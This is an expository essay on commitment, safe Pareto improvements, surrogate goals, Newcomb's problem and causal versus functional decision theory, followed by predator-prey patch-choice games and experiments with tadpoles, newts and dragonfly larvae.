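As in the parked-car case, refusing deters threats only if the gang can tell which companies refuse and finds it worthwhile to leave them alone. The gang can also commit to a policy, like the proposer who always offers one coin. If it never checks a company's policy before threatening it and publishes the files of every company that refuses, refusing has no effect on the number of threats, and companies that know this should pay.

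### When both sides commit

A responder who has committed to refusing fewer than nine coins may meet a proposer who has committed to offering one. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar case. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, both successors are committed to incompatible demands.

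This can happen even if neither side makes a mistake. Suppose each of two parties can demand six or four of ten coins. If both demand six, neither gets anything. If both demand four, they share the other two coins and get five each. If the demands differ, each party gets what it asked for. Let q be the chance that the other party demands six. The average results are then

demanding six: 6(1 − q)

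demanding four: 4q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − q

Demanding six is better when q is below 1/5. If two parties each put the chance q at 10%, both will demand six and get nothing, although neither has chosen a dominated option.

Being able to read each other's plans does not prevent this either. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

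| What the assistants choose | Value to the first person | Value to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. Suppose each person expects the other's program to insist on its favourite slot unless it faces a program that never gives way. Each person's best reply is then a program that never gives way, and if both choose one, no meeting takes place. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency may make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible, although it can also help cooperative ones.

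The parties could try to agree on a compromise in advance, but they may disagree about what would happen without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, discuss the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would avoid a crash. But if each driver is confident that the other will swerve anyway, each sees the coin toss as a loss. Even a driver with doubts has a reason to pretend to be confident, since this may win a better deal.

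### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider parties, or principals, who each have a representative make the decision for them. They propose that the principals agree on a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in the representatives' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the representatives would have played under the old instructions. The principals can therefore agree to the change without having to predict that.

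In their main example, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want the oil under a desert that lies between them. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Demand, with army | Refrain, with army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, with army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
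| Refrain, with army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can improve on this as follows:

1. Both options with an army strictly dominate both options without one, so the commissions would normally consider only the four cells at the top left. If both demand the desert, there is a war and each country gets −3.
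2. The parliaments instead tell their commissions to choose only between the two options without an army.
3. They also tell the commissions to value the results as if they had armies. If both make a demand, for instance, each commission must treat the result as −3, although its country really gets 1.
4. The commissions now face the same payoffs as in the four cells at the top left, so they should make the same demands as before. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

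Both countries gain by ordering their commissions to choose among strictly dominated options, and the parliaments can know this without knowing how likely war was. For example, if each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war would have been 1/16. The orders then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

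Each parliament has to make its order conditional on the other's. If Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia could keep its own and take the desert. So each parliament tells its commission to follow the new instructions if the other commission has matching ones, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can form a Nash equilibrium between the principals, as long as ordinary play would give each at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, relies on promises that the parties can check after the game.

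The case for the new instructions is itself a dominance argument. The states are the ways in which the commissions might play, and the new instructions are at least as good for each country in every state. It therefore needs act-state independence, which here means that the commissions must not change their demands because of the new instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions to secure this:

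- Representatives never choose strictly dominated options, and removing those options does not change what they do.
- If two games without strictly dominated options have the same payoffs, apart from the names of the options and the scale of each player's payoffs, representatives play them in the same way.

Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that removing dominated options is implausible if the representatives can make commitments of their own or play repeatedly. One objection to the other assumption is that names and context affect how people play. A commission might demand the desert more readily when no soldiers are involved, even if its instructions attach the same penalty to a clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be treated as extra information, separate from the game. The assumption would then either not apply or require carrying over the context along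 with the options. This reply protects the assumption but leaves the parliaments to judge which context matters.

### Deflecting threats

Sometimes one party can make such a change alone. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra goal that its owner does not care about, hoping that threats will target that goal. The company with the stolen files might make its negotiating agent care slightly more about keeping a file of random digits secret than about keeping the real files secret. The gang would then threaten to publish the digits, and it would lose nothing by switching because the agent would pay as readily as before. But a failed negotiation would no longer hurt the company.

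Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that private information is an obstacle, because the two sides often don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. Another objection is that a party able to commit alone could simply demand the best deal for itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may want to protect a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas a reputation for going along with safe improvements should usually help it.

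### Payments and bets

Many games have no dominated options to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments can help in some of them and an outside investor can help in more. For example, suppose that in a game of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Instead of driving, they write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If both write "dare", they choose a harmless outcome worth 6 in total and together pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security, so each still ends up with −9. Otherwise they get their usual payoffs and the holder gets nothing.

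The drivers sell this security beforehand. A buyer who thinks each driver will write "dare" with probability 1/6 values it at 24/36, or 2/3, and the drivers keep that sum however they play. The drivers don't need beliefs about each other, though the buyer needs beliefs about them. The sale must not affect what they write, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the price until the game is over.

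They also tested several methods, though not the one with investors, on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because they could argue over how to divide the gain.

### Which improvement, and at what price

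If several safe improvements are available, the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever one the other side wants, since most of them remove the worst outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a guarantee that doesn't require giving way. They find the lowest payoff each player gets among the outcomes that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. In the meeting game, these outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and the lowest payoff is 1 for each person. Slot 3 also gives each person 1.

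Their programs first work out what would happen by default. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the improvements it would accept, and they choose one that is on both lists. A person loses nothing by adding outcomes to their list that give the other person no more than this minimum, or no more than that person would have had anyway, provided the other person does not respond by bargaining harder. If both people do this, each is sure of at least 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher guarantee is possible in general.

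The proof assumes that both people are certain the other will not punish them for a longer list. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, now says that the procedure needs revision because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. In the ten-coin example, the fallback might give two parties who both demand six coins four each instead of nothing. If the other party demands six with probability q and four otherwise, demanding six then earns 6 − 2q on average and demanding four earns 5 − q, so demanding six weakly dominates. Two parties who would have demanded four and received five each may now both demand six and receive four each.

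To prevent this, a party could promise to make the same demand whether or not the other side accepts the fallback. The Center calls this participation independence. But a party could keep that promise by demanding six coins from everyone because it expects most of them to accept the fallback. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the party to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would reject the fallback. In this example, it would demand four coins, which avoids a clash with anyone who has rejected the fallback. The Center has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

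## Sellers and predictors who anticipate the choice

In bargaining, the responder's policy could change the proposer's offer only if the proposer learned of it. Sellers and predictors instead forecast the agent's choice, and some of them set the options before the agent arrives. The options then reflect how the agent chooses, even though nothing the agent does now can change them.

### Newcomb's problem

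The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The chooser knows that a predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and that she put the million in the opaque box if she expected the chooser to take only that box and left it empty otherwise.

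| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each column, so it strictly dominates. But suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). People who take only the opaque box then get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, the averages are

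only the opaque box: 1,000,000p

both boxes: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Taking only the opaque box has the higher average payoff whenever p is above 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

Evidential decision theory uses the second calculation and recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice has no effect on what is already in the boxes. In a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) describes the dispute as being about whether a rational choice aims at good news or good effects.

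In the parked-car case, choosing better columns resolved the problem. Here, if the columns are "she predicted correctly" and "she predicted wrongly", neither choice dominates. The chance that she is right may well be the same for either choice, so these columns are evidentially independent of the choice. But they are not causally independent of it, because if the million is in the box, taking both boxes makes her prediction wrong. The original columns are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice, so each side can say that its own table is the proper one.

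Nozick defended the causal view with a case about heredity, which he retold in his reply to readers' letters in Gardner's 1974 magazine column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man knows that his father was one of two people, one of whom carried a gene that kills in the mid-thirties and also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball, since no career can change who his father was. He concluded that dominance reasoning needs only causal independence. He also admitted that an analogy can't force a verdict on a harder case, and that whoever offers one should explain why the harder case seems less clear.

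Of the 148 readers whose letters Nozick counted, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers slightly favor taking both. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose only the opaque one.

Causal reasoners expect to leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000. Joyce defends them by replying that the predictor gave them a worse pair of boxes and they took the most money they could from it. No one can use the problem to take money from them, because a causal reasoner who expects the opaque box to be empty will pay no more than $1,000 to play.

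### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give the predictor something to sell. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no coin or other source of chance that she can't predict. His profit depends on her prediction as follows:

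| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities that the buyer gives to the three columns before he chooses. A causal reasoner argues like this:

1. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the chance that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the chance is p₀ + p₁.
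2. These chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
3. That box holds at least $1.50 on average and costs $1. Buying it therefore promises a profit of at least $0.50.

The seller, however, expects to profit. The box the buyer chooses contains $3 only if she predicted his choice wrongly, which happens a quarter of the time, so she makes $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 per sale on average. Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with her estimate, because he then knows which box he chose. An evidential reasoner buys nothing, because he recognizes before choosing that picking a box is evidence that it is empty.

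No single option in the table dominates another. However, a fair coin toss between the two boxes averages a profit of $0.50 in each of the first two columns and $2 in the third, so this mixture strictly dominates buying nothing. By the theorem that links mixtures to beliefs, buying nothing is therefore not the best option under any belief about her prediction, so the causal reasoner always buys a box. In the theorem, the columns have the same probabilities whichever option he chooses. The seller makes money because his choice is evidence about her prediction, so the probabilities conditional on each option differ.

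The seller can profit even if she predicts only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box instead of $3, a causal reasoner still expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying, and she still makes 5.5 cents per sale on average. Most people are about this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, after about 2.2 million rounds, had won 61% more rounds than it had lost.

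### Paying to avoid the offer

In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and is due to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

On Monday, the causal reasoner forecasts Tuesday's choice just as an onlooker would. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. In the first version, a lucky buyer could still gain $2. Here, he is certain to lose the fee whatever the boxes contain, even though the predictor makes mistakes. He could have kept his money by turning down both offers.

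His reasoning on Monday isn't what traps him. Even an evidential reasoner would pay if he knew that he would reason causally on Tuesday.

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, gets a similar result without a fee. An agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and take either an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes with $100 between them. A predictor has put the $100 in the box she expects the agent to leave, or $50 in each if she expects the agent to take the envelope. The expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, and a causal reasoner in Room 2 would take a box. The causal reasoner foresees that this box would almost certainly be empty and so chooses the $35 in Room 1, even though the envelope in Room 2 holds $40. Spencer objects that a perfectly rational agent never needs protection from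 its own way of choosing.

A causal reasoner ignores what a choice reveals while making it, but has to take that information into account in later decisions. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues from cases of this kind that the mismatch allows guaranteed losses and that causal decision theory is therefore wrong.

Spencer rejects the theory too, but doesn't think a guaranteed loss is enough to refute it. His example is a variation on one of Ahmed's. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if she expected the agent to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet either that the predictor was right, risking $75 to win $25, or that she was wrong, risking $25 to win $75.

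| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet she was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet she was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is right about 90% of the time, so at the second step everyone should bet that she was right. A causal reasoner who knows this and thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely values taking the opaque box alone at (75 − 125)/2 = −$25 and taking both at −$15. Taking both then leads to a certain loss of $15, although the second row of the table gives a certain gain of $25.

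Spencer finds neither step irrational. He compares the agent's earlier and later selves to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who do badly together even though each chooses well. But the two-room case differs from a prisoner's dilemma. If the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both selves value every option in Room 2 above the $35, so a conflict between them can't explain the choice of Room 1.

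### Coins and stable credences

A buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict picks a full box at least half the time and makes a profit on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that standard causal decision theory never requires the coin. At most, it allows a toss when the two boxes look equally good, and a buyer could also break such ties alphabetically. The seller might also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a causal reasoner would pick a box without it. If the buyer is a computer program with no source of randomness, a seller who has its code can work out exactly what it will do.

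Another defence is that the causal reasoner stopped thinking too early. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, discusses a man in Damascus who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death goes to whichever city is written in an appointment book, which someone filled in weeks ago from reliable predictions. If the man thinks the book says Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But once he notices that he is about to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book says Aleppo, and so reason to stay in Damascus. If he keeps revising his beliefs and leaning towards whichever city looks better, he will normally end up thinking the book is equally likely to name either city, with no reason to lean further. Something other than reasoning then has to break the tie. Gibbard (1992) notes that this sort of balance can arise whenever adopting a strategy is evidence about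 the state, even without a rational opponent.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, applies the idea to the boxes for sale. On his version of causal decision theory, an option must still look best at the moment of choice. Buying box 1 fails this test, because a buyer about to do it should expect box 2 to be the full one. Buying nothing also fails, because a buyer about to refuse should expect both boxes to be full. So the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how that indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

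If the seller can foresee the buyer's choice, no choice is stable, and neither is indecision. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could also accept that there is no rational advice to give. His reply shows that causal reasoners need not buy the box that looked fuller at first. But a seller would look for causal reasoners who are easy to predict, and Schwarz's reply gives them no firm guidance.

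Ahmed's case "Dicing with Death" adds a further option for the man in Damascus, who can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city. If Death can't predict the coin, this raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. Yet a causal reasoner who is torn between the cities already thinks that his chance is a half, so he sees no point in paying. A commentary also called *Dicing with death* replies that the result depends on what Death can foresee. If survival is worth 10, death 0 and the fee d, the average results are:

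| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner, who stays undecided | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal reasoner does better in the first two rows only because indecision gives him a free way to randomize. If a person can stay undecided, an evidential reasoner presumably can too. Ahmed had the third row in mind, and the commentary concedes that staying undecided is not stable there either, so causal decision theory may approve of nothing.

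### Are such offers fair tests?

Causal theorists might reply that their theory wasn't designed for such odd offers, but Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many will, because the offers closely resemble Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory at its best. They also want a theory that works for predictable agents such as computer programs.

A better objection is that any theory does badly against someone who rewards its rivals. For example, a rich eccentric could give a million dollars to everyone who reasons causally. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, but unlike such a prize, the boxes for sale lead causal reasoners to hand over money they could have kept. This gives a seller a reason to seek out causal reasoners and make them the offer.

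Evidential reasoners are open to a scheme of their own. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI system that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for his honesty has the system's code. Suppose that he finds out whether there is a scandal and then demands $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the system will pay. Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential reasoner would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. A causal reasoner refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal. Counting both the payments and the scandals, the two policies cost on average

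paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Some philosophers try to repair causal decision theory instead of replacing it. If the buyer evaluated whole plans on Monday and then stuck to the best one, he would not pay to opt out, because refusing both offers dominates paying. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) develops a version that also gives the right answer about Spencer's rooms. But planning does not help a buyer who faces only the boxes, and it makes the advice depend on when planning starts. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has a brain scan on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. A plan made on Thursday can influence the scan, so it should include taking one box. Without the peppermint decision, planning would start after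 the scan, and the same person should take both boxes.

The buyer could also use several sets of probabilities instead of one, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. He would then buy nothing, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better on any probabilities. This rule preserves dominance between single options and prevents the loss. The drawback is that he must be cautious about his own choices even when he has a definite opinion about what he will do.

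### When a disposition decides which situation arises

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The chooser can see whether the million is there, so the choice is no longer evidence about it, and an evidential reasoner takes both boxes too. Yet the predictor has usually put the million there for people who would take only that box, and not for people who would take both. An evidential reasoner would therefore pay, before seeing the boxes, to commit to taking only that one.

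The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example has the same difficulty. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town if she thinks he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, he is $1,000 better off if he keeps the money, whatever else is true. But if he would keep it, the driver sees this and leaves him in the desert.

In both cases the better policy includes a strictly dominated choice, and the chooser cannot make the kind of commitment that bargainers use. Some theorists hold that no commitment is needed. They argue that the hitchhiker's table for the choice in town is misleading, because a hitchhiker who would keep the money is almost certainly still in the desert, not in town choosing between $1,000 and nothing. On this view, an option can dominate within a situation and still be wrong, because the disposition to take it stops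 the situation from arising.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares generalize this in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a decision procedure and ask what would happen if that procedure gave each possible output. An accurate predictor has in effect worked out the output in advance, so a different output would have meant a different prediction. The agent therefore takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, pays the driver, and refuses to pay blackmailers whom its refusal would have deterred. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect agents that follow this type of theory to decline to buy the boxes as well.

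The theory also offers the explanation Nozick demanded. Whether the son has the gene doesn't depend on a prediction of his career, so a different decision wouldn't change whether he has it, and he can become an academic. The predictor, however, put the million in the box because of what she worked out about the chooser.

### Objections to choosing by disposition

Schwarz has reviewed functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and thinks its advice is plainly wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance that anything similar will happen again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but has made a mistake this time. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim has already been blackmailed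 and can't choose to change that. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow their theory end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on who is compared with whom. Causal reasoners do better among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, or who can see a million dollars in a transparent box. Functional reasoners do better when the comparison counts how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz thinks the second comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but he isn't persuaded by it that the agent's later choices are rational. The disagreement over dominance thus becomes a disagreement over which comparison matters, and the agents' results can't settle that.

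Even the engineer has other options, such as changing what the agent cares about. A causal reasoner with a strong sense of pride would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail. Blackmailers would mostly leave it alone, and its refusals would fit its own preferences. Schwarz would build a causal reasoner that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never occur.

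Functional decision theory can also have strange implications when other people use the same procedure. Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the procedure's output were "no children", the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so according to the theory he should have children, although nothing he does can affect whether he was born.

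A more technical problem is that a decision procedure is a mathematical function, so its output for a given input is fixed. Supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically impossible, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility. If the procedure in fact takes one box, the supposition that it takes both implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it is full. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends the theory, acknowledges that a full statement of it needs an account of such suppositions and a way to measure how similar two algorithms are.

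The missing measure of similarity matters for ordinary sellers. A seller who runs a copy of the buyer's program has clearly computed the same output. A seller who guesses from the buyer's age and past purchases may also be right 75% of the time. Functional decision theory tells the buyer to leave the boxes alone if her guess would have been different had his procedure given a different output. If her guess would have been the same, the theory tells him to reason as a causal theorist does, and he may buy a box.

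## Predators and prey: when being predictable is the danger

The seller with the two boxes would have lost money to a buyer who chose by a coin toss she couldn't predict. Prey may also gain from being hard to predict, and biologists have studied when they do. A choice between two feeding places shows the basic problem.

### Two patches

A prey animal can feed in a rich patch, where a day's food is worth 3, or in a poor patch, where it is worth 1. An attack costs it 4. Suppose first that danger strikes both patches alike:

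| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rich patch | −1 | 3 |
| Poor patch | −3 | 1 |

The rich patch is better by 2 in each column, so it strictly dominates the poor one, however likely an attack is.

Now suppose that a predator picks one patch to search each day and attacks the prey if it is there:

| | Predator searches rich patch | Predator searches poor patch |
|---|---|---|
| Rich patch | −1 | 3 |
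| Poor patch | 1 | −3 |

Neither patch dominates any more. A fixed habit also harms the prey if the predator learns it, because prey that always feeds in the rich patch then gets −1 a day and prey that always feeds in the poor patch gets −3.

Both animals can instead use a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing each patch with a certain probability. To find the Nash equilibrium, assume that a catch is worth the same to the predator in either patch:

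1. Let p be the chance that the predator searches the rich patch. The rich patch is then worth 3 − 4p to the prey on average, and the poor patch is worth 1 − 4(1 − p), or 4p − 3.
2. If one patch were worth more, the prey would always feed there and the predator would follow. So the two must be equal, which makes p three quarters. Each patch is then worth 0 to the prey.
3. Let x be the chance that the prey feeds in the rich patch. The predator catches it with probability x by searching there and 1 − x by searching the poor patch. These must be equal too, so x is one half.

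Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs. If the rich patch's food becomes worth 4 instead of 3, the predator searches there seven eighths of the time, but the prey still splits its time evenly. The rich patch dominates again only when its food is worth more than 5, because the prey then does better there even if an attack is certain.

### What dominance leaves out

Dominance reasoning can't determine how often the prey should feed in each patch, because it only rules options out, and it rules out none here. Feeding in the rich patch more often raises the prey's average payoff if the predator searches the poor patch and lowers it if the predator searches the rich one, so no mix of the two patches dominates any other.

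The prey can't get them from a belief about the predator either. If it thinks p is below three quarters, it should always feed in the rich patch, and if it thinks p is higher, it should always feed in the poor one. At exactly three quarters, every mix is equally good, including always feeding in the rich patch. The even split matters only because of how the predator would respond to any other mix.

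*Maximin* reasoning picks the strategy with the best worst case. Prey that feeds in the rich patch with probability x gets on average

if the predator searches the rich patch: 1 − 2x

if the predator searches the poor patch: 6x − 3

The lower of these is highest when x is one half, where both are 0. An even split therefore guarantees the prey an average of 0 against any predator that can't tell where the prey will be on a given day, whereas the best guarantee from staying in a single patch is −1. Unlike equilibrium reasoning, maximin requires no information about what the predator wants.

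The two methods agree here because being caught is equally bad for the prey in both patches and a catch feeds the predator equally well in both. Suppose instead that a catch in the rich patch is worth twice as much to the predator, perhaps because prey there are fatter. In equilibrium, the prey then feeds in the rich patch only a third of the time. But if the predator keeps searching the poor patch, the prey averages −1, while an even split still guarantees it an average of 0.

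### Experiments with free predators

In 1994 the biologists Don Hugie and Lawrence Dill published a model in which whole populations of predators and prey choose among habitats. They found that the number of prey in a habitat often depends only on how risky the habitat is, not on how much food it offers. More food brings more predators instead, as in the two-patch game.

Few experiments could test this, because most allowed only one side to move. Steven Lima objected in 2002 that biologists were treating predators as fixed sources of risk rather than as animals that respond to prey. In the two-patch game, the prey should avoid the rich patch completely if an experimenter cages the predator there, since a payoff of 1 is better than −1. But if the predator is free to move, the prey should still spend half its time in the rich patch. An experiment with a caged predator would therefore overestimate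 how much free predators keep prey away from good food.

Hammond, Luttbeg and Sih (2007), in *Predator and Prey Space Use*, let dragonfly larvae and tadpoles move freely in arenas with one patch rich in tadpole food and one poor in it. On their own, large tadpoles strongly preferred the rich patch and the dragonflies preferred it weakly. When the two were together, the large tadpoles spread evenly and the dragonflies strongly preferred the rich patch, much as the game predicts. The results for small tadpoles did not fit the prediction, since neither they nor the dragonflies favoured either patch. The dragonflies tended to leave patches with little tadpole food, which they don't eat, and hardly reacted to the tadpoles. So they seem to have gone where the food should attract prey, rather than following the tadpoles themselves.

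The result has not always held up. Luttbeg, Hammond and Sih (2009), in *Dragonfly larvae and tadpole frog space use games in varied light conditions*, found that dragonfly larvae were not more common in the rich patch overall, so they didn't push the tadpoles to spread out evenly. The larvae may have been avoiding each other, because they also eat each other.

*Predator-Prey Interactions Shape Thermal Patch Use in a Newt Larvae-Dragonfly Nymph Model* (Gvoždík, Černická and Van Damme, 2013) tests a version in which warmth takes the place of food. Newt larvae prefer water at 21–26°C. The researchers put one larva in each of eight aquaria, with water at 20–25°C near the top and 13–14°C at the bottom, and let a dragonfly nymph loose in four of them. Some nymphs had gone without food for a week and others had just eaten. The researchers recorded each animal's position hourly from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.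 They also ran an outdoor version with ten newt larvae in each of 19 tanks and a nymph in ten of them.

In both settings the newts used the warm patch less when a nymph was present, although outdoors this held only when the water was below 25°C. The nymphs spent no more time in the warm patch when they were hungry, and in the aquaria their position was not significantly correlated with that of the newts. Gvoždík and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the "life-dinner principle", which says that selection is stronger on the prey because a prey animal that makes a mistake loses its life, while a predator loses only a meal. The newts behaved as if the nymphs would follow them to the warm patch, although the nymphs did not and spent less time there than the newts did.

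Whether the rich patch dominates may depend on how the predator hunts. In *Predator hunting modes and predator–prey space games* (Luttbeg, Hammond and colleagues, 2020), tadpoles shared an arena with either a dragonfly larva, which waits for prey to come close, or a salamander larva, which swims around looking for it. The dragonfly larvae favoured patches with more algae, the tadpoles' food, even when there were no tadpoles in the arena, and tadpoles stopped favouring those patches when a dragonfly larva was present. The salamanders did not favour the patches with more algae, and tadpoles kept favouring them when a salamander was present. This makes sense if an active hunter is about as likely to find a tadpole in one patch as in the other, because the rich patch then dominates, as in the first table.

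Predators in the wild also learn and forget, and prey lose feeding time when they move. *Predator-prey shell games*, a 2002 simulation by Mitchell and Lima, includes both effects. If the predator moves at random, prey do best by staying put, because moving exposes them to starvation and attack without any benefit. If the predator remembers where it has found prey, they do better by moving around. The best strategy was usually to favour the richer patch without always feeding there, rather than to split evenly, as in the two-patch game.

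Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *Spatial Heterogeneity in the Strength of Plant-Herbivore Interactions under Predation Risk*, a 2013 study of bison in wolf country, describes how predators that can't tell where prey will be may instead watch the prey's feeding grounds and so drive the prey to poorer ones. But Palmer et al. (2022) note that free-ranging prey often don't behave as biologists expect. They propose adding time to maps of risk, since an area that is dangerous at one hour may be safe at another.

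### Unpredictable escapes

In the two-patch game, every meeting is an attack that lowers the prey's payoff by the same amount. *Nash equilibrium of attack and defense behaviors between predators and prey*, a 2025 simulation, counts every encounter as a kill. Real prey often escape, but a predator that can predict their route has an advantage.

Tentacled snakes, which live in water and eat only fish, show how large this advantage can be. Fish have a fast reflex for escaping disturbances in the water. A hunting snake moves its body slightly to trigger the reflex, then strikes where the fish's head is about to be. Kenneth Catania reports in *Born Knowing* (2010) that the snakes are born with this ability. He tested newborn snakes that had never hunted, with a thin transparent sheet between them and the fish (*Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles*). They still aimed where the head would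 be, even when a glass barrier kept their movement from triggering the reflex. The reflex presumably survives because it works against most other predators.

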